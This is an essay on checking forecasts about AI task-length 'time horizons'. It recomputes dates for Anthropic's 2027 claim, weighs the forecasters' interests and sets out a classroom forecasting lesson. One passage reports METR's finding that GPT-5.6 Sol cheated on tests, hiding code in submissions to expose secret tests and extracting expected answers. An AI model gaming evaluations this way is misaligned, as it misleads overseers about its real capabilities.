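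The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can delegate those with confidence.

One testable version of the claim is "By 31 December 2027, METR will report that a public AI model has a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours on software tasks." The 160 hours equal four working weeks. A stricter version would require 80% success, and a more generous one would accept 80 hours, or two weeks. It is best to choose a version before calculating any dates, because afterwards people may pick the version that gives the answer they want. The question also needs a backup source in case METR stops publishing, such as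 another tester that doesn't belong to an AI company.

### A "could" and an "if"

Favaro and Clark gave a year, 2027, but no probability. Their word "could" is consistent with a 5% or a 95% chance, so if 2027 ends without such an AI, nobody will be able to show they were wrong.

They also stated the condition "If this trend holds", meaning that time horizons keep doubling about every four months. The rest of the forecast is arithmetic, so a reader mainly needs to judge whether the trend will hold. They later describe a future in which it stalls, perhaps because larger models stop improving or because chips and electricity run short. They say they included this future for completeness and don't think it likely. That suggests they would put the chance of a stall well below half, but they don't give a number.

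### Redoing the sum

The date depends on the present time horizon, the doubling time and the length of task required:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required length / present horizon)

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Going from 16 to 160 hours takes about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is 13 months, which gives April 2027. A reader can check this without logarithms by doubling 16 repeatedly, which gives 32, 64, 128 and 256. The figure passes 160 between the third and fourth doublings.

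The same model's horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 160 hours from there takes 5.7 doublings, which moves the date to early 2028. The table also shows results for a horizon of two weeks instead of four, and for the slower doubling time of seven months that METR first estimated. The last column gives the longest doubling time at which the claim would still come true by the end of 2027.

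| Task length | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Longest doubling time that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 50% | December 2026 | July 2027 | 9.3 months |
| 160 hours | 50% | April 2027 | February 2028 | 6.5 months |
| 80 hours | 80% | October 2027 | December 2028 | 4.6 months |
| 160 hours | 80% | February 2028 | July 2029 | 3.8 months |

At a 50% success rate, the claim could come true even if growth slowed considerably. At an 80% success rate and four weeks, it would come true only if growth were slightly faster than Anthropic's own figure. Unless both sides agree on the success rate beforehand, each could say in December 2027 that the same results had proved it right.

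Readers can quickly check the doubling time using Anthropic's examples. Favaro and Clark wrote that the company's models managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. In the second year, task length rose eightfold, which is three doublings, or one every four months. In the first year it doubled every 2.7 months, so on these figures growth was slowing down. But METR's revised measurement for the middle model is one hour instead of an hour and a half, which makes the two years' growth rates nearly the same, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

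Newer results fit the four-month pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If task length was 16 hours in March and doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours in late August, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Repeating the calculation from 40 hours in September with the 3.6-month doubling time again gives April 2027. This agreement is encouraging for Anthropic, although most of the human completion times behind METR's new measurements are estimates.

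### What the sum leaves out

The starting figure of 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true horizon was twice as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or four months, earlier. The forecast would change much more if the tasks are a poor guide to real work.

OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours in November 2028. Doubling every five months, which is closer to the pace between March and October, would move the date to May 2029. The 80% horizon hardly grew in that period, so extending its trend gives no useful date.

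Other tests on real work also suggest caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capability index. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

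The calculation also leaves out anything that would change the doubling time. The doubling time could shorten if AI becomes more helpful to its developers, or lengthen if there is a chip shortage or a long pause. An AI that can do weeks of work may still cost too much, or its users may not be allowed to let it work unsupervised.

### Comparing it with other forecasts

Other people rarely forecast exactly the same event, but a forecast of a harder one still helps in testing a claim. A Superhuman AI Researcher would almost certainly be able to do software tasks that take weeks. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so they should consider Anthropic's claim at least as likely. Someone who doubts their forecast may still accept Anthropic's claim.

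The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was much more cautious. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, whereas doubling every four months from 3.1 hours in March gives about 16 hours. For the 50% horizon, the same trend gives about 83 hours, compared with 24 in Cotra's January forecast.

When forecasts range this widely, it is more useful to find out why they differ than to take the middle. These forecasts differ largely over whether the fast growth since 2024 will continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but Faisal's 3.6 months is some evidence that the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

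Forecasts that agree may share a source. Witkin writes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted METR's graph on X. Ten articles that rely on that graph are using the same set of measurements.

### Interests and evidence

Anthropic sells the AI whose future it describes. Customers and investors who expect Claude to do weeks of work have a reason to spend more now, and according to Newsroom America, the company recently went public very successfully. Anthropic also had a political purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that it planned to talk to lawmakers about self-improving AI in the following months.

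But Favaro and Clark also published evidence that weakens their case. They called the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and some of their most useful cautions are in the footnotes. For example, they report in the main text that a Claude model proposed a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In a separate set of cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both sets.

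Independent forecasters have interests and loyalties too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the field a small world and mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has given some of the most alarming recent warnings. Jurkovic, who built the first *AI 2027* timelines model with Lifland, also contributed to METR's November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues. Two warnings from close colleagues are weaker evidence than two from strangers, though these ties don't make anyone dishonest.

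METR depends on AI companies for access, so critics quoted in the same Mother Jones article doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

Sceptics can also profit from their conclusions. Faisal describes Naam, one of the best-known critics of these forecasts, as an author and investor, and Naam asks his readers to buy subscriptions. Writers known for either doubt or alarm about AI may lose readers if they change their minds.

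Everyone in this debate has a stake in it, so a motive isn't enough to dismiss a claim, but it is a reason to look for evidence that the claimant doesn't control. The four-month doubling time does well on this test because METR publishes its data and code, and outsiders have repeated the analysis. Anthropic's surveys and internal code records do badly, as does the later acceleration it reported, for which it redacted most of the strongest evidence.

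### Earlier predictions and a promise to yourself

Anthropic had earlier made a bolder forecast, for early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's description of the AI it expected: more skilled than the most capable humans, able to work on its own through tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The June claim keeps only the tasks that take weeks and allows until the end of 2027. If early 2027 passes without the more powerful system, readers should still remember the earlier forecast when they judge the later, easier one.

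Favaro and Clark also wrote that in 2026 AI could begin to complete tasks that take people several days. METR's results support this, but it was an easy prediction because METR had already measured 16 hours, or two working days. Cotra's forecast is a better example because she gave a middle estimate and a range, and publicly acknowledged it when AI progressed faster than she had forecast.

The last step is to decide which future observation would change the reader's estimate. By the end of 2026, a four-month doubling time gives a 50% horizon of about 83 hours and a seven-month one gives 41. METR's intervals for long tasks are so wide that this difference would not show which rate is right. By mid-June 2027 the figures are about 215 and 70 hours, which are easier to tell apart. A reader who gives the 160-hour claim a 60% chance today might write down that she will raise this to 85% if METR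 then reports more than 150 hours, and lower it to 30% if the figure is below 80. Writing this down makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and governments can use signposts for the same reason.

She should also distinguish benchmark results from real work. If METR reports 200 hours while OpenAI's agents still fail most half-day jobs, Anthropic's claim has come true on METR's tasks, but offices can't yet give agents weeks of work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't.

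### The same steps for a sceptic

Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind benchmarks should also be made testable. One could ask whether OpenAI's agents will still have an 80% horizon below one hour on research tasks in October 2027. If his figure of 16 minutes doubled every four months, it would be about two hours by then.

Naam's result depends on the choice of 80% success, a correction for unclear tasks and broken tools, and less than a year of data. He reports that the correction makes little difference to his overall conclusions. The choice of success rate makes a large difference, since growth is faster at 50%. Naam used published figures, so readers can redo his calculation. Judged by these steps, he has good evidence that agents are still unreliable at real research, but weaker evidence that they will remain so.

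### When to ask an expert

Some parts of a forecast need more than care and a calculator.

| Question | Can a lay reader check it? | Who could help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event clear, and does the sum give the stated date? | Yes | Nobody needed |
| What did the author predict before, and who gains? | Yes | Nobody needed |
| Do the test tasks resemble real work? | Partly | People who do that work, and people who design tests |
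| Does the curve suit the data? | Rarely | A statistician |
| Can better software make up for a shortage of chips? | No | AI researchers, and economists who study innovation |
| How soon will companies use the AI? | Partly | Managers and economists who know the industry |

Problems with test design, for example, are easy to miss from outside. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often cheated. For instance, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests, and once extracted source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, which someone who saw only the final number would have had no reason to ask about.

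The scale used to measure AI ability can also mislead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. Without equal units, it is hard to say whether AI is improving exponentially or whether a new model is a big leap. Fithian found an example in METR's data, where some tenfold gains in task length were much easier than others. A lay reader can understand the objection but would need a statistician to judge how much it changes the forecast.

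It helps to choose experts for their knowledge of the specific question rather than their fame. A researcher who builds AI models may know no more than an accountant does about how soon accountants will use them. Among experts with the right knowledge, those who have made predictions with specific dates and published corrections deserve extra weight, as do those who have seen evidence that others haven't. An expert who has seen confidential data may be better informed, but her listeners have to take more of what she says on trust.

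When two experts disagree, the most useful question is what each expects to happen by a certain date that the other doesn't. If one expects AI to complete most of OpenAI's four-hour research tasks by next summer and the other doesn't, the results by then will help show who is right. If both expect the same results, they probably disagree about what those results mean for real jobs, and people who do those jobs may be better judges of that.

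### A lesson for the classroom

Pupils can practise this in about an hour and do some scoring later in the term. The teacher hands out two short passages, such as Anthropic's claim about weeks-long tasks and Naam's argument that real work lags behind. In pairs, pupils underline each word that two people could read differently, then rewrite each passage as a yes-or-no question with a deadline and a source for the answer. Pairs then swap questions and look for a result that would leave the answer unclear. This usually takes several attempts, so it needs about half the lesson.

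Each pupil then privately writes down a probability for every question and one reason for it. After a short discussion, the pupils may change their answers, but they keep the first ones so they can see whether the discussion helped.

A question about the end of 2027 is no use for marks this term, so the class also needs some with earlier answers. Pupils could forecast whether METR will publish a 50% horizon above 80 hours by the last day of term, or whether OpenAI will report success on more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. For practice on the day, the teacher can use past events that pupils are unlikely to know about. Did AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025? (Yes.) Did green hydrogen cost less than $5 a kilogram in 2024? (No.)

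The class can mark the answers with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the pupil gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A pupil who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it didn't happen, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

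In the next table, two pupils lean the same way on every question, but one always claims to be certain.

| Did it happen? | Careful pupil | Score | Certain pupil | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 100% | 0 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| No | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | 0.17 | | 0.20 |

Both pupils were on the right side four times out of five, but the certain pupil's one mistake added a larger penalty than all the careful pupil's doubts combined. Pupils also get the best expected score by forecasting honestly. If a pupil believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Her expected score would be worse if she said 100% (0.30) or 50% (0.25).

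Five questions are too few to rank pupils reliably. If every event has a 70% chance, a pupil who always says 70% will average 0.04 lower, and so better, than one who always says 50%, but luck typically moves her five-question average by about 0.08. She would need roughly 80 unrelated questions to reduce the effect of luck to half of her advantage. A larger class doesn't help, because all the pupils answer the same questions. It is better for teachers to discuss why a confident forecast failed than to give a prize for the lowest score.

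### Does training help?

There is good evidence that brief training improves adults' forecasts of world politics. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of the randomised tournament that Mellers and colleagues described. The training took less than an hour and taught skills such as looking for comparable past events, averaging several estimates and reviewing mistakes. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters'.

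That would lower a score of 0.21 to between 0.19 and 0.20. The gain is small for one forecast but worth an hour's work for someone who makes many. However, the participants were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and their questions were mostly short-range, so the gain might differ for school pupils or for forecasts of AI several years ahead.

Older students could follow the lesson with a tabletop exercise like the AI Futures Project's. They should write down their probabilities before and after the exercise, because working through vivid scenarios can make unlikely events seem more probable. Scoring both sets later would show whether the exercise had made their forecasts more accurate.
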